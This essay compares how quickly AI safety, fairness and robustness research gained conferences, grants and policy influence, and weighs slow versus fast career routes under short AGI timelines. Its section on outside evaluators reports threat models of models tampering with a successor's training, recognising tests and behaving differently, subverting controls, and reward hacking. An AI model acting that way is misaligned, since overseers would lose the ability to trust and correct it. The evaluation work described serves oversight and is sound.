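Whether safety was faster or slower than robustness depends on when robustness began. Robustness reached both milestones more slowly than safety if it began in 2007, whichever start date is used for safety, and faster if it began in 2017. The evidence for 2007 is stronger. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, as further proof that the field was well established before 2014. *SoK* (2016), a survey of machine learning in security, lists a paper called "Adversarial Machine Learning" from the fourth AISec workshop, in 2011. Joseph and three of his co-authors on that paper later wrote the textbook of the same name. A 2017 start would mean that robustness produced a textbook within two years, which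 would be odd because the textbook's authors had been working on the subject for more than a decade.

Safety looks slower when milestones are required to last. Fairness's conference passed the three-year test, and its grants passed narrowly. Robustness's conference also passed, but the record for its grants is unclear. Safety has not yet passed with either a conference or grants. SLES failed, so the earliest public programme that could still pass is the Alignment Project, which began 109 months after the ICML workshop and 78 months after SafeAI. Both waits are longer than either figure for fairness, so under this stricter test safety is slower than fairness on grants as well as on the conference, from every starting date.

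AI safety resembles robustness in that both fields had public grants before their first conference. Robustness had them four years before, and safety almost two years before. Fairness held its first conference 13 months before its public grant programme began. This comparison doesn't depend on when each field is taken to have started.

### The resemblance to robustness

Safety and robustness researchers have similar habits, and both did most of their early work inside the main conferences. The organisers of the early safety workshops put robustness first among their aims and invited security researchers. In a summary they wrote for ICML, they named adversaries as the first thing a system should be robust to.

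The similarity has grown since then, as AI safety has moved from philosophical arguments about superintelligence to mostly running experiments. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, classifies 67 percent of events from 2005 to 2013 as foundations and strategy, but 6 percent of those from 2024 to 2026. Technical safety rose to about 60 percent.

Silva and Oduro also compared the methods in safety and ethics papers:

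| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

A safety researcher who writes prompts to defeat a chatbot's safeguards works much like a robustness researcher who alters a stop sign to fool a vision model. Both need a model, an attack and a way to score the result. A fairness researcher auditing a hiring system may also need a company's records and some knowledge of employment law.

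These methods suit the main conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* classifies 92 percent of 56,800 papers from five leading conferences as empirical. Nearly all safety papers appear at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, compared with only 66 percent of ethics papers. This fit helps explain why safety, like robustness, went so long without its own conference.

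The conference that AI safety eventually got, IASEAI, was closer to what fairness researchers wanted from FAT* than to SaTML. It addressed governments and the public as well as other researchers. The speakers the OECD announced for the first IASEAI conference included the OECD's own secretary-general, the journalist Maria Ressa and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. For SaTML, IEEE invited papers on subjects such as new attacks and ways to verify a system's properties.

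### The resemblance to fairness

Fairness and safety both began with a judgement about which harms matter. In their 2014 workshop summary for NeurIPS, Hardt and Barocas described growing anxiety about machine learning in areas such as employment, healthcare and policing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about machines that people could not control. Robustness researchers also want to prevent harm, but they can study altered images without taking a position on discrimination or human extinction.

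Such judgements invite public argument. Silva and Oduro argue that the usual scope of AI safety counts some people's suffering as a catastrophe and other people's only as bias. They cite a 2023 interview in which Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that other issues would stop mattering once everyone was extinct. *Studying People to Study AI* describes a related criticism, that AI safety's ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) made the field's members think alike and kept outsiders away.

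*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts the ways people engage with the tensions between safety and ethics into four types: confronting the other side, disengaging from it, working alongside it on separate problems, and trying to build critical connections with it. Robustness researchers have had disputes over history and credit, but none that need a classification like this.

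The American grant programmes for fairness and safety are also similar. NSF ran both with outside money, from Amazon for fairness and Open Philanthropy for safety, and its Division of Information and Intelligent Systems took part in each. Both closed to new applications, the fairness programme after 29 months and the safety programme after less than 11.

But the funding may have taken a similar form more because NSF likes to share costs than because the two fields are alike. NSF involved its social-science directorate in the fairness programme but ran the safety programme entirely through its computing directorate. It treated safety as a technical subject, much as DARPA had treated robustness.

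The controversies over fairness and safety also differed. A study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, published in PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (FAT*), found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. People could argue about what to do, but the systems were on sale and anyone could test them. Much of the argument over safety is about systems that nobody has built yet. That may be why fairness brought lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists together at a conference within 38 months, while safety took far longer to attract a similar mix.

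### Government institutes before a lasting conference

AI safety got a government institute unusually early, and in this it resembles neither fairness nor robustness. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, 15 months before the first IASEAI conference and well before the first ILIAD. Fairness had a conference for years without getting a government institute of its own, and so far the same is true of robustness.

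AI safety has grown in roughly the reverse of the order sociologists expect of a speciality. In Mullins's model, researchers first find one another, then gather at a few institutions, and only later acquire official roles. Safety researchers had found one another by 2023, but governments were offering them permanent jobs before the researchers had agreed on what their field was. In their 2026 call for papers, the organisers of the first Critical AI Safety Workshop complained that AI safety had acquired considerable money and institutional power while its basic disciplinary standards remained far from settled.

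The evidence supports only the narrow claim that governments created lasting institutes for AI safety before researchers had established a lasting conference under the field's own name. The Oxford conference took place nearly 11 years before the British institute opened, but it was the second part of a larger conference on artificial general intelligence and does not seem to have become a series. AIES and AAAI's track on safe and robust AI also came before the institute, but neither counts as a dedicated safety conference.

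Even in that narrow form, this is the best-supported of the three readings of the field's timetable. It does not depend on a starting date, and the British institute has passed the three-year test, while IASEAI and ILIAD are still too new for it to apply. Robustness remains the better comparison for how safety researchers work and where they publish. The comparison with fairness mainly helps explain why people argue about the field.

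### Fifteen times the papers, under three times the staff

The number of AI safety papers has recently grown much faster than the field's staff. The three main conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, about 15.5 times as many. Over the same period, the estimated number of dedicated staff rose from 400 to 1,100 full-time equivalents, or 2.75 times as many.

Part of the difference comes from the size of the conferences. They accepted 4,998 papers of all kinds in 2022 and 12,249 in 2025. The growth in safety papers therefore splits into two factors:

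15.5 ≈ 2.45 (growth of the conferences) × 6.3 (growth in safety's share)

Dedicated safety staff grew at about the same rate as accepted machine-learning papers in general, so something other than staff growth must explain the rise in safety's share of those papers.

The number of conference papers per full-time technical researcher rose nearly eightfold, from 0.16 in 2022 to 1.24 in 2025. Higher staff productivity can't explain all of that increase, and it is much more likely that newcomers outside the staff count wrote most of the additional papers.

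Newcomers don't explain all of the growth either. About a third of safety papers before 2026 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. Even if that share applied in 2025, and the share in 2022 was as high as the 56 percent found in 2019, the number of linked papers would have grown about ninefold, from 27 to roughly 250. Some of these links are loose, such as a grant or a single co-author at a company. Some established researchers may also have started sending conferences the kind of work they would once have posted on a forum. Short fellowships probably contributed too, since fellows can write papers without appearing on an organisation's staff list. One estimate is that fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the total staff counted in 2025.

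The paper count helps show how many machine-learning researchers have taken up safety problems. It is also the only one of the two measures that allows a comparison with fairness, because nobody has made a matching count of fairness staff. But it can't show how many people could keep working on a problem that conference reviewers dislike. The staff count is better for that because it includes people who publish little at machine-learning conferences, such as the policy specialists who make up much of the 1,100.

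A paper count can also miss a field's successes. *A genealogy of AI safety* tracks training on human feedback, which began as an alignment method. It finds 25 preprints on the subject in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the increase to the method's shift from a safety topic to standard practice. A researcher who uses it today to make a chatbot more helpful may not think of the work as safety.

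The measured growth of AI safety research depends heavily on how the field is defined. ETO's *AI safety* uses a much broader definition and counts 11,829 articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024. American output grew by only 66 percent over those years, while China's grew by 365 percent. Under the narrower definition, the number of papers at the three main conferences rose from 9 to 370 over the same period, an increase of about 41 times. Work on making AI reliable was already large and grew steadily, while research on misalignment and misuse started from almost nothing.

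### Whether fairness and robustness are fair comparisons

Two fields are too few to establish a normal pace, so the evidence can support saying that safety was slower than fairness to get a conference, but not that it was slow for a young field. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared five larger areas of AI using 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 and twelve measures of influence and collaboration. The areas developed quite differently. For example, research on the web and information retrieval stayed close to industry, while machine learning's collaboration with companies shrank. If areas that share methods and conferences vary this much, a third or fourth comparison field could easily fall outside the range set by fairness and robustness.

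Selection is a more serious problem. Fairness and robustness are natural comparisons because they succeeded, and a topic that faded after two workshops would be much harder to notice. The timeline in *SoK* records some of these less successful workshops alongside AISec, which lasted. KDD, a large data-mining conference, hosted a workshop on privacy, security and trust in 2007 and 2008, and one on security informatics in 2010 and 2012. ICML hosted a workshop on learning, security and privacy in 2014, which *SoK* described two years later as the only one so far.

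Topics that never get a conference have no wait to record, and leaving them out makes the usual wait look too short. Safety's 103 months may be slow compared with fairness but still better than most new topics do. This selection doesn't affect the direct comparison with fairness, because both waits are known.

Overlap between the fields also complicates the comparison. In Silva and Oduro, 549 of the 2,182 safety papers are about attacking or defending models. Classing all of those as robustness would leave safety with 1,633 papers over six years, slightly fewer than the 1,778 on fairness. The similarity between safety and robustness is partly a result of the definitions, because a quarter of the papers counted as safety are about attack and defence.

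The institutions overlap too. IEEE (2025) named fairness, security and privacy as main subjects in its call for the 2026 SaTML conference. *Studying People to Study AI* recruited researchers mainly through IASEAI because, unlike FAccT and AIES, it attracts many technical safety researchers as well as people from other disciplines. Of the 93 people who completed the survey, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI's social side, 25 worked on governance and ten on ethics and philosophy. Later milestones therefore belong less clearly to one field than the early workshops did, so the conference dates are less precise than a month and a year suggest.

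### What ChatGPT's release does to the comparison

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when AI safety was six years and five months old as a research field. Fairness was almost eight years old and already had its conference and grants. The release therefore came at different stages in the two fields' growth, which a simple count of years does not show.

The grant comparison is the least affected by ChatGPT's release. NSF published the SLES call only three months later, and an agency needs longer than that to agree a programme with outside partners and write the rules. The first SaTML conference met ten weeks after the release, so its organisers must also have planned it beforehand. The textbook, the government institutes and IASEAI all came later, when public interest in AI was much greater.

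It is more informative to compare the fields at the age safety had reached when ChatGPT came out. Safety then had workshops, a university centre and a course. Fairness reached that age in May 2021, when it had all of these plus a conference and a public grant programme. Robustness, counted from 2007, reached it in May 2014, when it had an annual workshop and a special issue of a journal but no dedicated conference or large public programme. Before ChatGPT, then, safety was behind where fairness had been at the same age and somewhat ahead of where robustness had been.

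Shares of papers follow the same pattern up to that point, then change abruptly. When each field was about six years old, fairness accounted for 2 to 3 percent of papers at the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, and safety for less than 1 percent. At about nine years, fairness was still at 2 to 3 percent, while safety had reached 6.4 percent.

ChatGPT probably shortened safety's wait for a conference, so it can't explain why safety took longer than fairness to get one. ChatGPT is a much bigger problem for the view that safety resembles neither field. Governments might well have created safety institutes eventually, but it is hard to imagine several of them doing so within months of one another in 2023 and 2024 if ministers had not just seen from ChatGPT what the technology could do. The unusual order of safety's milestones may therefore reflect when the field was young more than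 what kind of field it is.

Calendar years have another weakness, which is that machine learning was many times larger in 2024 than in 2008. The tenfold growth of the five conferences in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* between 2014 and 2024 works out at about 26 percent a year:

(12,026 / 1,206)^(1/10) ≈ 1.26

Steady growth at this rate would have produced about 54,000 papers over the eleven years, close to the actual total of 56,800, so each wait can be measured by the number of papers published during it. The robustness figures below also assume that each year from 2008 to 2013 had as many papers as 2014.

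| Field | Papers before public grants | Papers before dedicated conference |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, from December 2014 | About 9,000 | About 6,000 |
| Robustness, from December 2007 | About 17,000 | About 40,000 |
| AI safety, from June 2016 | About 29,000 | About 50,000 |

By this measure, safety grew more slowly than both fields. It is still slower with a 2019 start, though only narrowly in the comparison with the robustness conference. The measure makes any field that starts late look slower, because more papers now appear in one year than once appeared in five. Larger main conferences also give researchers less reason to set up their own. But switching to this measure puts robustness ahead of safety and leaves fairness ahead, just as changing the starting dates did for the conference.

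## How long it takes for milestones to become influence

New York City passed a law against biased hiring software seven years after fairness researchers held their first main workshop. The first comparable law took almost eight years for AI safety and more than 16 for robustness. Influence here means a traceable change in a law, an official standard or a company's practice that draws on a field's work. Companies sometimes changed their practices much sooner than legislators changed laws, and many of the changes owe as much to politics and accidents as to research.

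### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use software to score or sort job candidates to have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, and to publish the results. *NYC Local Law 144*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, dates the proposal to 27 February 2020 and the law to 11 December 2021. Enforcement began in July 2023, eight and a half years after the first FAT/ML workshop.

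The auditor's main job is to calculate an "impact ratio" for each group, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines like this:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the software.

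Fairness researchers took part in writing the detailed rules. The research institute Data & Society sent comments (*Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*), and AI ethicists spoke at a public hearing in January 2023, according to HR Brew (2023). But the impact ratio comes from American employment law. Regulators were comparing selection rates between groups in the 1970s, long before the first workshop on fairness in machine learning.

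Researchers had less success where the rules needed a new measure. Some software gives candidates a score instead of accepting or rejecting them, so the city had to decide how to compare scores. Its first draft compared each group's average score, and a revised draft compared the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argued in *Local Law 144* (2023) that both methods can miss bias. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but the men in that half score about 90 and the women about 60. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet an employer who interviews only the top tenth of candidates would interview no women. The city's final rule still used the median method.

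The law took seven years to arrive, has not achieved much so far, and may not yet have made hiring fairer. *Null Compliance* (2024) looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. *Auditing Work* (2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies in 2025 and found 17 possible breaches, compared with the one the city had found.

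### One European law for two fields

The EU AI Act became law in June 2024. Developers of high-risk systems, including hiring and credit-scoring software, must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and try to correct them. They may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to do this under strict conditions. This permission is consistent with a standard argument in fairness research that deleting ethnicity from the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because a postcode can stand in for it. Indrė Žliobaitė, who co-organised the 2012 Brussels workshop, had published a version of this argument by 2016, though it is unclear whether the drafters got it from her.

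Firmer evidence links the AI Act to Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face-analysis systems, from the first FAT* conference. The European Commission cited the study in its February 2020 white paper on AI and proposed the Act 14 months later. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, whose systems the study tested, reacted much faster than the EU. Within about seven months, all three had released new versions that made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women.

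The Act also requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks, including poisoned training data and "adversarial examples". Researchers coined both terms, so this is the clearest trace of research in any of these laws. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning has no legal force, but its link to research is nearly as clear. Its co-author Alina Oprea is a professor who studies poisoning attacks, and the taxonomy's short history of the subject goes back to the same papers on spam filters that Biggio and Roli cite.

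| Influence | Date | Wait from first workshop | Wait from first conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness: companies correct face-analysis systems | By about September 2018 | Under 4 years | About 7 months |
| Fairness: New York City's law | December 2021 | 7 years | 3 years 9 months |
| Fairness: bias provisions of the EU AI Act | June 2024 | 9 years 6 months | 6 years 3 months |
| Robustness: NIST's taxonomy | January 2024 | 16 years | About 11 months |
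| Robustness: robustness requirement of the EU AI Act | June 2024 | 16 years 6 months | 1 year 4 months |

Counting from the first SaTML conference understates how long robustness took to gain influence. NIST had published a draft of its taxonomy in 2019, and the Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned adversarial examples. Both came before the conference, so it can't have caused them.

Measuring the wait from the first workshop has a different problem. Fairness and robustness entered EU law on the same day, so the seven-year gap between their waits is just the gap between their starting dates. With the later start, in 2017, the wait for robustness was only six and a half years. The EU was writing one large law about AI and used what each field had ready, whether the field was seven or fourteen years old.

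### Safety reached companies before legislators

Alignment research changed products before it changed any law. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Shane Legg and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without having to define one, by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. OpenAI used a descendant of this method to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It released InstructGPT in January 2022, five years and seven months after the first safety workshop. Like the corrections to face-analysis systems, the method improved the product, so neither case is good evidence of how soon researchers can persuade a company to do something costly.

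Frontier safety frameworks are a better test. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more capable models to specified safeguards. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need stronger protections before releasing it. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic credited the idea to the non-profit now called METR, which tests advanced models. By December 2025 enough companies had such policies for METR to publish an updated comparison of their common elements.

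The EU was the first to make similar duties law. The Commission's 2021 proposal set no duties for general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute was among the groups that lobbied to include these models. The final Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including by attacking them. The Act presumes a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025.

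In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill that the political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored. He then commissioned a report from a group led by prominent academics. A year after the veto, he signed a less strict law that drew on the report. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, a practice Anthropic had adopted voluntarily about two years earlier. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

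The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker than these laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that left six companies to police themselves. It called for "four layers of controls and auditing" but gave no dates. The companies have since agreed to some deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

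### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders had tested models for years before companies let them work inside. OpenAI dates its support for independent tests of early versions to the launch of GPT-4, in 2023. But these tests often came just before release, when the company had already been using the model itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late:

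- A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company before anyone releases it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
- A model may recognise a test and behave differently.

Apollo Research, which began as a non-profit and now also sells monitoring software, has an interest in this conclusion, but it is not the argument's only source. Apollo cites a January 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which showed how little auditors can learn if they can only send a model questions and read its answers. That paper appeared at FAccT, the conference that grew out of fairness research.

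According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies each gave METR access early in 2026 to their most capable internal model, including its unedited reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes him comparing this to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.

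Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that its six members had company equipment and workspace. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own training or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week project on whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

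These arrangements are narrower than the promises that led to them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short, but notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do it and that the evaluators are well chosen.

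Gyges's more basic objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that hosts some of those employees. Ties like these might require an accountant to decline an audit.

METR's reports provide some evidence both for and against an evaluator's ability to influence a company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the cuts. Earlier that year, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version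 in response. An evaluator with no legal powers can therefore still make a company reconsider, at least when the company wants its approval.

The table gives the waits for safety, measured from the ICML workshop of June 2016 and from the first IASEAI conference in February 2025.

| Influence | Date | Wait from first workshop | Timing relative to first conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback used in InstructGPT | January 2022 | 5 years 7 months | 3 years before |
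| Anthropic's safety framework | September 2023 | 7 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months before |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | June 2024 | 7 years 11 months | 7 months before |
| California's law | September 2025 | 9 years 3 months | 7 months after |
| New York's law | December 2025 | 9 years 5 months | 10 months after |
| White House accord | September 2026 | 10 years 3 months | 1 year 7 months after |
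| METR's team inside Anthropic | October 2026 | 10 years 3 months | 1 year 8 months after |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | November 2026 | 10 years 4 months | 1 year 9 months after |

### How safety's ideas reached companies and governments

Much of AI safety's influence came through company staff. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016 and led Anthropic when it published the first framework. This route is fast because no professor or regulator has to bring the idea in, but it depends on who runs the company, and staff who disagree with the leadership may have little effect.

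Non-profits developed most of the details. METR worked on frameworks before governments required them, and it had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it placed a team inside the company. Apollo Research had tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. Neither organisation trains doctoral students or needed a dedicated safety conference to establish itself. Philanthropic money and short training programmes probably mattered more to their growth than any of the academic milestones.

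Public advocacy has had mixed results. Campaigners got legislators in California and New York to consider safety bills, but the first California bill failed. In September 2026 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the government's confidential framework for reviewing advanced models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement, still too new to have a record, that seeks an international agreement to slow AI down.

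Academic work contributed in these cases but is harder to find, so a count of safety's academic milestones would have been a poor guide to its influence. Academics led the Californian report, Bengio helped to chair the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the paper by Casper and colleagues supplied part of the case for evaluators. In fairness and robustness, by contrast, legislators took both evidence and vocabulary from academic papers.

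Accidents also helped. Basu presents the accord as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and ChatGPT had already made general-purpose models a higher priority for the EU. The researchers may have contributed mainly by having proposals ready when politicians suddenly wanted some, much as the bioethicists did in the 1970s. If so, the waits in the table depend partly on when the accidents happened, which a field cannot plan for.

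### A doctorate that ends in 2031

A student who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2026 will finish in autumn 2031. On 25 November 2026, Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent. On that estimate, the student will probably have almost four years left when it arrives.

However, the 65 percent is not the chance that the degree will be wasted. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that by minimal AGI, Legg means a system that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also match people's exceptional feats, such as devising a new scientific theory, three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. The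 student would graduate during that period, when governments might badly need people who understood these systems and didn't work for an AI company.

Legg's forecast could also be wrong. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years. By AGI, Hassabis means human-level ability across a broad range, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. Both men work for a company that is trying to build AGI, which is a good reason for caution about their forecasts.

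Recent experience is a reason not to dismiss company leaders' forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and expert forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics did worst, because they expected AI to improve too slowly. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035, with 2031 well inside it. This extrapolates a long way from short-range forecasts, but it shows why someone can take company leaders seriously and still not know whether a five-year degree is too slow.

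The student also won't have to wait as long as the fields did. A new field took seven years to affect a law, but AI safety already has venues, funders and people in government. Individual ideas have also moved faster. The face-analysis study took about seven months to change products and a little over six years to reach EU law. Casper and colleagues published their argument for deeper access less than three years before METR entered Anthropic, and human feedback took about four and a half years to go from a paper to InstructGPT. These are successes picked with hindsight, and most papers never influence anyone. Even so, a good paper from the second year of a PhD could matter well before 2031.

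### Choosing between slow and fast investments

Someone who wants to help can take a slow route, such as a doctorate or a university post, or a fast one, such as a fellowship or a secondment, in which an employer temporarily lends an employee to another organisation. Fast routes can produce results within weeks. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

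A simple model can help with the choice. Suppose a fellow begins useful full-time work at the start of 2027, and a doctoral graduate begins at the start of 2032. From then on, the graduate achieves *r* times as much each year as the fellow. Each year of research during the doctorate is worth a fraction *w* of a year of the fellow's work. The graduate's total catches up with the fellow's *x* years after the start of 2032, where:

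x = 5(1 − w) / (r − 1)

| Graduate's yearly output compared with the fellow's | Catches up if doctoral research counts for nothing | Catches up if it counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2042 | 2037 |
| 2 times | 2037 | Mid-2034 |
| 3 times | Mid-2034 | Spring 2033 |

If the most important decisions come before 2032, the fellow has more influence on them in every case shown. If they come in the late 2030s, the person with the doctorate has more influence, unless the degree adds little to their yearly output. The multiples are guesses and vary a lot between jobs. A professor who trains ten researchers may achieve several times what one researcher could, but a doctorate may add nothing for an engineer who builds tests at a company.

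The model also leaves out the rest of the field. AI safety fellowships already produce far more people than the field's few professors could supervise. One more fellow may therefore add less than assumed in the table, and one more professor may add more. That weakens the case for everyone choosing the fast route, even if short timelines are likely.

Some slow investments produce influence sooner than others. A funder that pays for a university post in 2027 might fill it the next year with an experienced researcher, who could teach and advise officials immediately. The researcher's first doctoral students would not finish until about 2033. Under short timelines, funding posts for people already trained makes more sense than funding new five-year degrees. A student who is unsure can keep both a doctorate and urgent work open by choosing a supervisor who allows long secondments and by working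 on problems that produce useful results early. Leaving a doctorate for an urgent job is also much easier than becoming a professor without a doctorate.

### What can't be improvised

A good reason not to put everything into fast investments is that an established field supplies reviewers, regulators and independent experts, who can't be trained in a few months when a crisis arrives. New York City's law shows the risk of not having them. According to *Auditing Work*, the law didn't clearly define who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, software sellers and auditors ended up working out the details themselves. Financial auditing works better largely because accountants have qualifications, professional rules and a career to lose.

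The accord could lead to the same problem on a larger scale. Six of the world's richest companies have promised to hire auditors within weeks, but few people are qualified to audit an advanced AI model. METR is already working inside two of the six. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong and should hold no equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a company can't find people who meet these conditions, it may hire a firm that knows how to run an audit but not how a model might cheat on one.

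University posts can also protect people who disagree with the industry. A professor with a permanent job can call a safety test worthless without losing the next contract, while a non-profit that depends on a company for access takes a bigger risk by saying the same.

This reply is strongest under long timelines. Under short ones, a professional body that takes ten years to build would arrive too late. But the need for trustworthy auditors would remain, and probably grow, if minimal AGI arrived in 2027. Experienced people from neighbouring fields, including robustness researchers, security testers and financial auditors, could fill some of the gap faster than new graduates. Governments can also hire quickly, as Britain's institute did.

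### AI that does research

AI systems could shorten these delays by doing much of the research themselves. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, though METR suspects these answers are too high. In the spring of 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. Models have improved a lot since then.

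Speeding up one part of a job has limited effect if the rest stays slow. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by this factor:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If coding is half of a researcher's work, even instant coding only doubles the researcher's speed. Any further speedup depends on how much of the other half AI can take over, such as choosing which experiments to run. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a related model to ask how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

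The same calculation applies to influence. About 62 months passed between the first FAT/ML workshop and the proposal of New York City's law, and another 40 between the proposal and enforcement. If AI had made the first period ten times shorter, the total would have fallen from 102 months to about 46, making the whole process only about 2.2 times as fast. Most of the remaining time would have been spent on votes, consultations and rules. AI could help draft those rules, but people would still need time to debate them, and elected politicians have good reasons not to hand that debate over to AI.

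The doctoral student might finish in three years with AI doing much of the work, which would make the degree a safer choice. But the same tools would help companies build more capable models sooner. If research in her field and at these companies speeds up equally while legislatures keep their usual pace, laws will fall further behind the systems they are meant to govern, and more will depend on people who already work in companies and governments.
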